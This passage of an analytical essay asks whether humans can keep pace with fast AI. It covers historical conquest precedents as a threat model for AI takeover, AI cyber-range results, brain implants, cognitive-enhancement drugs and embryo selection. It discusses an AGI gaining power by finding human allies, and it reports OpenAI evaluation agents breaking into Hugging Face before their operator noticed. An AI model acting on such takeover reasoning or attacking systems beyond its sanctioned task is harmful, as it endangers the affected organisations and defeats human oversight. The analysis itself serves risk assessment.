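Small groups have sometimes seized power from far larger ones. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés began the conquest of the Aztec empire of about 6 million people with some 400 Spanish soldiers, and Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire with about 180. Both forces later grew to over 1,000, according to *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025). Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian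 Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, attributes these victories to modest advantages in technology, strategy and experience. He infers that an AI might not need an enormous lead either, but cautions that he isn't a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

The main objection is that infections from the Old World explain much of the conquerors' success in the Americas, as the historian Alfred Crosby and the geographer Jared Diamond argued. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and a civil war followed. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had killed 90% of the Aztecs, there would still have been 1,500 of them for each of Cortés's original soldiers. But an epidemic on that scale also kills commanders and causes famine, so a society that loses 90% of its people probably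 loses more than 90% of its strength. Disease doesn't explain the Portuguese victories, though Afonso captured ports rather than empires.

The Spaniards also had local allies who opposed the Aztecs and made up most of the soldiers on Cortés's side. In a comment on Grace's guide, Kokotajlo replied that an AGI could find such allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between people. This answers the objection about numbers well and suggests that Christiano's comparison of budgets overstates what an AGI would need.

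The conquests are much weaker evidence about speed. The Spaniards didn't think faster than the Aztecs. Their advantage in technology came from centuries of development, so the Aztecs had no chance of making their own steel weapons before the war ended. A developer four months ahead might have a larger advantage while its lead lasted, but its rivals would soon have the same tools.

### How long a lead lasts

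The best *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, are also about four months behind the best *closed* models, which only their developers control. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model five months older, scored 153.5.

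The gap varies by ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared models' skill at attacking computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar comparison. The table converts the gaps into subjective time at fifty times human speed.

| Ability | When measured | Open models' lag | Subjective time |
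|---|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months | 12.5 years |
| General (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months | 17 years |
| Computer security (AISI) | 2025 | 6–10 months | 25–42 years |
| Computer security (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months | 17–29 years |
| Computer security (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months | 25–29 years |

These estimates are rough. The newsletter Interconnects points out that comparisons like Epoch's use simple test set-ups without the coding tools the models were trained with, so they give an incomplete picture.

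The leading companies are much closer to one another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 within a month in early 2026. Epoch AI's scores for these models differ by less than 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. A company that is four months ahead of the open models may therefore be only weeks ahead of its nearest rival.

But these gaps are between released models, and a company may have a better one it hasn't released, as OpenAI did when its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If AI also made progress ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, though the lag might shrink if the followers' own AI was good enough at research.

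### Computer attacks

Speed probably matters more in computer security than in any other contest. An attacker can study software without a laboratory, test ideas within seconds and keep a discovery secret. The attacker can then act on the discovery over the same network that connects them to the target.

AISI tests this ability on simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*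 reported tests in which Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but on December 1 it announced that two had. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

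| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection but no security staff, a standard Windows defense was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

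Even so, the results suggest that a small lead can be decisive against a particular target. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer four months ahead could complete tasks only 1.8 times as long. But GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, while the two newer models got through every time they finished a run.

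In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. An AI thinking at fifty times human speed could do almost a year's worth of human thinking in the week between the end of the attack and that discovery. The agents didn't take over anything beyond computer systems, but the incident shows that many copies can carry out an attack before their operator realizes what they are doing.

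### Defenders with equally fast systems

Defenders can run fast AI too. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

The best evidence for this view comes from Mozilla, which makes the web browser Firefox. With early access to Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the developer knows about it. Once developers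 fix a flaw and users install the update, attackers can no longer use it against them.

Early access to the best models can turn a lead into an advantage for defenders. AISI describes the lag of open models as time for defenders to find and fix flaws before similar attacking ability becomes available without safeguards. A four-month lag may give a software company with a large security team plenty of time.

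The defenders' argument is weaker once a repair has to reach its users. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organization normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, because some people are slow to update. But attackers can sometimes work out the flaw from the fix itself. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, used public Firefox repairs that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. AI can speed up finding a flaw and writing the repair, but somebody still has to install the repair and check that nothing else breaks. A week's delay would give an attacker thinking at fifty times human speed the equivalent of nearly a year of thinking time to prepare.

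The NCSC now advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC also says none of its latest advice is new, so many organizations have presumably had years to follow it and haven't. Christiano's expectation that the world would be prepared by now looks too optimistic in cybersecurity. Replying to Delangue in The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI says a criminal group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

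Defenders also have to protect everything all the time, because attackers choose when and where to strike. If a network stops 99 of every 100 attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, those attempts would cost about $17,000. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because copies of one model share blind spots, and an alert security team might notice the first few and block the rest. Zero Energy had no such team, so AISI's results don't show how much difference one would make.

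Attackers can break into a government's computers without taking power from it. AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget reports that some of the British Department for Work and Pensions' online services were down for days after one such attack. The attacks caused serious disruption, but the governments kept functioning.

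A developer seeking dominance would have more to gain from breaking into its rivals' systems to sabotage their training or steal their research. But its rivals could use the same kind of attack to steal its best model and end its lead.

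## AI tools and brain implants as extensions of human thought

Mozilla's developers found hundreds of bugs in Firefox with an AI's help, and they needed only a screen and a keyboard to work with it. A person usually does better with an AI than without one. But a competitor could run the AI by itself, so people keep pace this way only if they improve on what the AI would do alone.

### People working with AI

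Chess has the longest record of such partnerships. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he played another grandmaster in a match where both could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters, and Kasparov attributed their win to a better way of working with the machines. Chess programs have become much stronger since then, and people now add very little to them. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all games between the best players now end in draws.

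Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same effect in other tasks in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Working together helped when people alone were better than the AI and hurt when the AI alone was better. Teams did relatively well at creating things such as text, though only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

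The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they tested older AI. Newer models don't necessarily strengthen the case for human-AI teams. As AI improves, it will be the stronger partner in more tasks, and in the experiments, adding a person made the result worse when the AI was stronger.

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers by deciding when to overrule it. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 34% of the questions, and the AI is right in 79% of those disagreements. The person therefore has to choose the right answer in 79% of disagreements just to match the AI alone. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that figure rises to 98%. Someone who could always tell which of them was right would raise accuracy from 99% to 99.7%, but few people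 can judge that well when they are wrong so much more often than the AI.

People can also fail to get information that an AI can provide. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they normally would. Some people using the models left out important symptoms, and some ignored correct suggestions. The study used models from 2024, and later ones may prompt users with better questions. But the failure had little to do with communication speed, since someone who forgets to mention a stiff neck would also forget it with a faster interface.

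Two large projects suggest that a person can still add something to the work of a large group of AI agents. When OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, staff moved useful results between groups of agents. Jarred Sumner noticed that the agents translating Bun were replacing functions with empty ones, and changed their instructions. However, nobody ran the same projects without the people for comparison.

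People have trouble judging from experience how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. In February 2026, METR said that AI had probably begun to speed up such programmers. It also said it could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because many of them didn't want to work without AI.

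### Losing the skill

That reluctance would matter less if people kept the abilities they had stopped using. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before they began using AI to 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

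Randomized experiments have found similar effects on learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without, and they didn't finish significantly sooner. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

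So the way people use AI affects how much they lose. The loss is most serious for people who hope to oversee AI, because they have to recognize the rare cases in which it is wrong. In the arithmetic above, a person whose accuracy fell from 70% to 60% would have to side with whichever is right in 86% of disagreements with the 90%-accurate AI, up from 79%.

### From electrode to cursor

Brain implants could connect people to computers more closely than a screen does. According to Vance, Neuralink's robot sews threads into the motor cortex, with electrodes that sit right beside the neurons. When a neuron fires, the voltage near it jumps for about a thousandth of a second, and the implant detects these spikes.

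A neuron in the motor cortex might fire faster when the person intends to move a hand to the right and more slowly when the person intends to move it left. One neuron gives a very noisy signal, so a program called a decoder combines many of them. A simple decoder calculates the cursor's horizontal speed *v* as a weighted sum:

v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each *r* is the rate of spikes at one electrode, and each *w* is the decoder's weight for that rate. The user tries to follow a moving target, and the program then picks the weights that would best have reproduced the target's motion. Another set of weights gives the vertical speed.

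Signals drift from day to day, so users have to repeat this calibration. Neuralink claims to have cut the time for some users from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week, according to a Russian news report, *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*. The company first trained a general model on recordings from its trial participants, who have used their implants for more than 50,000 hours in total. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper from outside the company, supports this approach. It describes a model that was trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people and improved decoding on eight other tasks.

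For speech implants, surgeons usually place electrodes in the brain area that controls the lips, tongue and larynx. As the user tries to speak, a decoder estimates the intended sounds and a language model picks the likeliest words, which supplies part of the fluency. The implant therefore reads instructions for movements rather than finished thoughts.

### How fast implants are

Neuralink announced in October 2026 that a user had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits a second, which it says is better than most people without a disability can manage. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. In Neuralink's earlier tests, users clicked on highlighted squares in a grid. In a grid of 900 squares, a correct click conveys nearly 10 bits, so 11.32 bits a second would be just over one correct click a second.

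*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for an ordinary mouse, which seems to support the company's claim. But tests of pointing devices commonly calculate bits from a target's distance and width, which may give a different number than a grid game would for the same performance. For now, a fast brain interface requires surgery. The same study tested Brainfingers, an interface that needs no surgery, and it stayed below 0.5 bits a second.

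In Neuralink's latest speech result, one participant produced 75 words a minute with a 5.8% error rate in the first week of use. A second Russian report, *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*, gave the figures in November 2026 and cautions that they are one person's early result and not confirmed for all users. Independent data are lacking.

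Academic groups have published peer-reviewed results for other implants. In the table, each word counts as six characters, including the space, and each character as one bit, the usual rough figure for English. At that rate, 75 words a minute is 7.5 bits a second.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting (Willett and colleagues, 2021) | 15 | 1.5 | – |
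| Attempted speech (Card and colleagues, 2024) | 32 | 3.2 | 2.5% |
| Attempted speech (Willett and colleagues, 2023) | 62 | 6.2 | 24% |
| Attempted speech (Metzger and colleagues, 2023) | 78 | 7.8 | 25% |
| Neuralink, one participant (2026) | 75 | 7.5 | 5.8% (errors) |
| Average typist | 51 | 5.1 | – |
| Fast typist | 120 | 12 | – |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 15 | – |

If Neuralink's figure holds up, its implant nearly matches the fastest published speed with about a quarter of the errors. This would be a great advance for people who can't speak. The implant would be faster than average typing but only half as fast as a healthy person can talk.

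By the same conversion, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 write about 200 to 310 bits a second. Musk predicted in October 2026 that Neuralink's data rate would far exceed speech and typing within a few years. Whether it can depends on how much information the brain has available to send.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behavior conveys about 10 bits of information a second. The estimate is based on how many different things a person could do in a given time and still do the task correctly. A fast typist, for example, writes two words a second, which comes to 10 bits at five characters a word and one bit a character. Small differences in how hard the typist hits a key don't count, because they don't change the text. English has only one bit a character because readers can guess much of what comes next. Typists rely on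 this too, and they slow down sharply when copying random letters.

The typist's hands might limit her speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a record holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in nearly 18 bits a second, while one who memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in only 4.9.

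Their full list runs from about 5 bits a second to about 50, with reading and recognizing objects near the top. The rates differ partly because they count different things. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits a second for speech measured by its sounds and 13 measured by its words. The figure of ten could therefore be off by a factor of a few, but Musk's hopes for implants require a rate thousands of times higher or more.

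A single human eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits a second, but nearly all of that information never affects what a person does. Zheng and Meister think this is partly because the senses work in parallel while thought does one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can't have a thousand thoughts at once.

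Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second even through a brain implant, so a telephone would work just as well. Neuralink's cursor-control record of 11.32 bits per second fits this prediction but is not a strict test of it, because a user who has to find and select targets on a screen has no chance to show a faster stream of thought.

### Objections to the estimate

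The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the total vastly higher. He called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The omission matters for an implant that controls a robotic leg, but much less for one meant to speed up thinking.

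Matt Angle runs the implant company Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in the question. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he accepts 10 to 50 bits a second as a measure of task performance but not of experience. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. A computer could send that bit for the player, but the player would miss the throwing, the catching and the fun. Angle also calculates that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each group, takes about 465 bits a second.

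He is right that an implant may need many electrodes even if a person makes decisions slowly. He compares the implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a license plate, even though the plate number takes only a few bytes to send. More electrodes can make a decoder more accurate even if the person has no more information to convey.

The objection most relevant to augmentation is that all these measurements come from behavior. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) notes that people might have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never shows up in what they do, and that its size remains an open empirical question. Jiang nonetheless doubts that it is thousands of times faster. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold as they evolved, yet the rhythms of their activity stayed at similar frequencies, possibly because brains have to keep time with muscles,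 which work at much the same speed in all mammals. This evidence is only suggestive, because it concerns the timing of brain activity and doesn't measure thought.

People can think hard while producing very little information. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes before choosing one of 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit a second. A faster connection to a computer would save almost no time in choosing that move or in writing a novel, whether the true limit on behavior is 10 bits a second or 100. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that there may be a speed limit on conscious thought that "no amount of neural engineering" can bypass. That may be too pessimistic about engineering in general, but it seems right about engineering that changes only the connection.

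### Reading, writing and adding capacity

An implant can read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or in theory do some of its work. People often discuss these three functions as one technology, though progress on them differs greatly.

| Function | Shown in people | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Cursor control, writing and speech, mostly from attempted movements | Thought at many times the speed of speech |
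| Writing | Hearing, touch, some sight, one-word messages | Instant skills or knowledge |
| Adding capacity | Nothing that speeds up or enlarges thought in general | An external module that works as extra brain tissue |

Even with better electrodes, a decoder that sent every word it detected would send many that the user didn't mean to send. As Jiang points out, the brain prepares words that a person decides not to say and activates words that the person merely reads or remembers. The user therefore has to select and confirm what goes out, which takes time and attention. Prediction can reduce the number of confirmations, just as a phone suggests the next word, but the user still has to notice when a prediction is wrong.

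Sending signals into the nervous system already works well for hearing. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve. The technology for touch is at an earlier stage. In an experiment Jiang cites, a paralyzed man controlled a robotic arm much better when electrodes in his brain gave him a sense of touch from its fingers.

Zheng and Meister harshly criticized implants for sight, writing in 2024 that every recipient of one kind had remained legally blind. A trial of a different chip, published in 2025, gives some reason for more optimism. The chip was placed under the retina of people who had lost their central vision, and 26 of the 32 people examined after a year could read smaller letters than before.

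All of these devices restore a sense. People have also sent messages from one brain to another, but so far very slowly. In 2014, *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* reported that a person in India had sent the word "hola" to someone in France, who received it through magnetic pulses to the head. Each letter took five bits, and the researchers sent the word seven times to guard against errors, for a total of 140 bits. The message travelled between the two countries by email, which could have delivered the word without the brain equipment.

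Uploading a skill would be far harder. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose ability depends on how the brain, the hands and the sound of the piano work together. A copy of one pianist's brain activity wouldn't work with another person's hands. Stimulation might speed up practice but wouldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether someone could write facts or abstract ideas directly into a brain, which would matter more for competing with AI than uploading piano skills.

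When Merge Labs launched in January 2026, it said it wanted to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals by methods such as ultrasound. Such methods can reach deep into the brain without an implant in the tissue. If this worked, it would remove one of the strongest reasons for healthy people to refuse a brain interface, but the company was describing research aims, not results.

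*From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (Serruya, 2026) proposes adding capacity to the brain. It begins with Dr. G., a surgeon who lost much of the left side of his brain to a stroke and now struggles to speak and read. Current speech implants can't help him because the tissue they would read from is gone. Serruya suggests an external module, either electronic or made of living cells, that would exchange signals with the rest of the brain and do some of the work of the missing part.

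Nobody has built this system. Serruya wants to start with epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains while doctors plan their surgery. They would do everyday tasks with modules of increasing complexity, from simple rules to neural networks. If passing signals between separated areas were enough, a patient like Dr. G. would need only a new connection. If performance improved only when the module did some computing of its own, the patient would need a replacement for the lost tissue.

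Serruya doubts that more channels would make anyone think faster. He compares them to extra USB ports, which don't speed up a computer's processor. A module with its own computing power is a better candidate, since it could work in parallel with the brain. But the person's neurons would fire no faster and would still have to use the module's output. He also suspects that the brain couldn't make full use of added cortex without matching additions to the deeper structures that work with it, though he treats this as a hypothesis to test.

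### What a healthy person would gain

For people who can speak and type, the main benefit of current implants is being able to communicate silently and without their hands, for example to instruct an AI during a meeting or while holding something. An implant might also pick up signals that people don't normally express, such as fatigue or the brain's reaction to an error, so an AI could pause when its user seemed to have noticed a mistake. Few people would have brain surgery for these conveniences.

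A recent Neuralink demonstration depended little on bandwidth. During a 72-hour session at his home, a man with the paralyzing disease ALS silently said "Hey, Neuralink" and described a task, and the AI agent Grok then took control of his computer to carry it out. The implant made this possible for him, but someone able to speak could get the same work from the agent by saying those few words aloud.

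The time a person spends directing an agent also depends on communication in the other direction. *Leverage Laws* (2026) describes an exchange of *I* bits, of which a share α goes from the person to the agent, by the formula

t = αI/ρ_in + (1 − α)I/ρ_out

Here ρ_in is the rate at which the person can give instructions, and ρ_out is the rate at which they can take in the agent's reports. Suppose an exchange has 200 bits of instructions and 800 bits of reports. If the person gives instructions at 10 bits a second and reads reports at 30, the exchange takes about 47 seconds. An implant that doubled the speed of the instructions would cut this to 37 seconds, and one that made them instantaneous would cut it to 27. Speeding up the instructions alone could therefore make the exchange at most 1.75 times as fast, not counting the time the person spends thinking about what the reports mean.

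## Drugs, genetic selection and brain emulation, and how long they take

An implant mainly changes how fast a person exchanges information with a computer. People who want to improve the thinking itself have proposed drugs, genetic selection and brain emulation. A drug works within hours, but a child selected as an embryo needs about 25 years to grow up and finish an education, and nobody yet knows how to emulate even a worm's brain.

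### Drugs and brain stimulation

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention deficit disorder and modafinil for excessive sleepiness. Methylphenidate raises the levels of dopamine and norepinephrine, which carry signals between neurons. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that gave methylphenidate, modafinil or d-amphetamine to healthy adults who weren't short of sleep. Each effect size in the table is the difference in scores between drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. The last column converts each effect size into a probability, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

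| Drug and ability | Effect size | Chance that a random person on the drug outscores one on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, all abilities | 0.12 | 53% |
| Modafinil, updating memory | 0.28 | 58% |
| Methylphenidate, all abilities | 0.21 | 56% |
| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 | 62% |
| Methylphenidate, sustained attention | 0.42 | 62% |
| Methylphenidate, self-control | 0.27 | 58% |
| D-amphetamine | No effect found | About 50% |

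If these effects carried over to IQ tests, which have a standard deviation of 15 points, modafinil would add about 2 points and methylphenidate about 3. They may not carry over, because the studies tested particular skills shortly after a dose. Roberts and colleagues also warn that the experiments don't reflect how people use the drugs, and that users have more faith in the drugs than the evidence warrants.

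An older meta-analysis put the effect of methylphenidate at 1.4, nearly seven times the later overall figure. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites that result but concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

The evidence for brain stimulation in healthy adults is no stronger. The most common method passes a weak electric current through the scalp. In 2015, Horvath, Forte and Carter pooled studies of single sessions and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined. Repeated sessions may do more. In a 2022 trial with 150 people over 65, Grover and colleagues used alternating current for 20 minutes a day over four days, and memory improved for at least a month. The result is encouraging for ageing, but it doesn't show that healthy younger adults would benefit.

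None of these methods makes neurons fire faster, but a drug might give people more hours in which to think. A drug that removed the need for sleep entirely would lengthen the waking day from 16 hours to 24, so a person could do 50% more thinking. Even that effect, remarkable for a drug, would be trivial compared with a fiftyfold speed-up. The main advantage of drugs is that adults can take them now.

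### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection begins with in vitro fertilization (IVF). A clinic fertilizes several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A company then calculates a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants:

score = b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + bₘgₘ

Each *g* is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2). Each *b* is the effect of one copy, which researchers estimate by comparing the DNA and traits of hundreds of thousands of adults. The parents can then choose the embryo with the best score.

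The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* reports that the American company Nucleus Genomics offers to screen embryos for up to 2,000 traits, including IQ. The number of traits is little evidence of how well the scores predict any of them.

The possible gain depends on how much embryos from the same parents differ. Suppose genes account for half the variance in IQ, or 112.5 of its 225 squared points. About half of that genetic variance lies between brothers and sisters, which leaves 56.25, and its square root is 7.5 points. The expected gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos, compared with choosing one at random, is then

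gain = E(max of n) × r × 7.5

E(max of *n*) is how far above the mean the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve falls on average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54. *r* is the correlation between the score and the embryos' real genetic differences in IQ. If the score were perfect (*r* = 1), selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 IQ points. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives this figure.

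| Embryos | r = 0.4 | r = 0.64 | r = 1 (perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 18.8 |

Selecting from ten times as many embryos less than doubles the gain. Few couples get ten healthy embryos from one round of IVF, and the best-scoring one may not lead to a birth.

### How accurate the scores are

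A genetic score can predict exam results without measuring any effect on the brain. If a variant is common in a well-off ethnic group or class of families, it will correlate with good results whether or not it affects the brain. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why tests on siblings avoid this problem. Siblings share their parents and home, so if the one with the higher score also tends to do better, the score probably reflects an effect of the genes. Parents choosing between embryos need this kind of accuracy because the embryos are siblings.

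According to the same post, the company Herasight claims a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, depending on the number of embryos. Researchers behind one commercial score report that its association with general ability within families is about 0.45. The formula's *r* is higher, because ability also varies for reasons other than genes. If genes account for half the variance, dividing 0.45 by the square root of 0.5 gives an *r* of about 0.64. At that accuracy, a gain of 6 points would take six embryos and a gain of 9 about twenty, so Herasight's claim is at least arithmetically consistent with a score this good.

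The 0.45 includes a correction for measurement error. Short tests measure ability poorly, which makes a genetic score look less predictive than it is, so the researchers estimated what they would have found with a perfect test. This is reasonable, since parents presumably care about ability rather than test results, but the corrected figure depends on how noisy the test was. A raw association of 0.32 becomes 0.45 if half the variance in test results is noise, but only 0.38 if 30% is. At 0.38, the gain from selecting among ten embryos would fall to about 6 points.

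Independent estimates have been lower. In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Gwern calculated a gain of about 3 points from the best of ten embryos, and a ceiling of 9 points for scores that use only common variants. Karavani and colleagues put the gain at about 2.5 points in 2019. Scores have improved since then as databases have grown, so the company figures could be right. The researchers who reported the 0.45 figure say that a score built from public data, which outsiders can check, confirmed their findings. They also found that the score kept only 66% of its effect in African Americans, which would reduce a gain of 7.4 points to 4.9.

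Michigan Public (2026) reports that two American professional bodies, one for medical genetics and one for reproductive medicine, say the science can't yet produce reliable estimates. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that selection has limited use for traits that vary continuously, as intelligence does. It is more favorable on disease, where choosing the lowest-risk embryo could cut relative risk by nearly half with some scores. Herasight itself writes in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* that customers can't judge a company's results unless it validates its scores properly and explains its methods. All the figures for intelligence are still predictions, because no children selected this way have grown up.

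Even a modest rise in average IQ can more than double the number of people with exceptionally high IQs. Among 10,000 children with average parents, about 14 would have an IQ above 145. If selection added 4.6 points to each child's IQ, about 35 would. The increase might matter for science if many thousands of families took part, but it would take a generation, and the additional scientists would still think at the usual human speed.

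### More embryos, or rewriting them

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but "likely not drastic" effects over the following 50 years. They thought eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could allow much larger changes. If laboratories could make hundreds of eggs this way, parents could choose from far more embryos. Laboratories could also turn cells from the best embryo into new eggs or sperm and breed several generations without anyone being born in between.

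Five rounds of picking the best of ten embryos, at *r* = 0.4, would add about 23 IQ points if every round worked as well as the first. The real gain would probably be smaller, because each round leaves less variation to choose from and the score becomes less accurate as the embryos become less like the people in the original database.

Gene editing would change variants directly instead of selecting among embryos. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and almost all have tiny effects. If each edit added a tenth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 150 edits. It would take 300 if half of them changed variants that don't affect intelligence themselves, which can easily happen because a variant often predicts a trait only by sitting near the one that matters. If each edit carried a 1% chance of harmful damage elsewhere in the DNA, an embryo with 150 edits would have a 78%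 chance of at least one such error. At 0.1% per edit, the chance would still be 14%.

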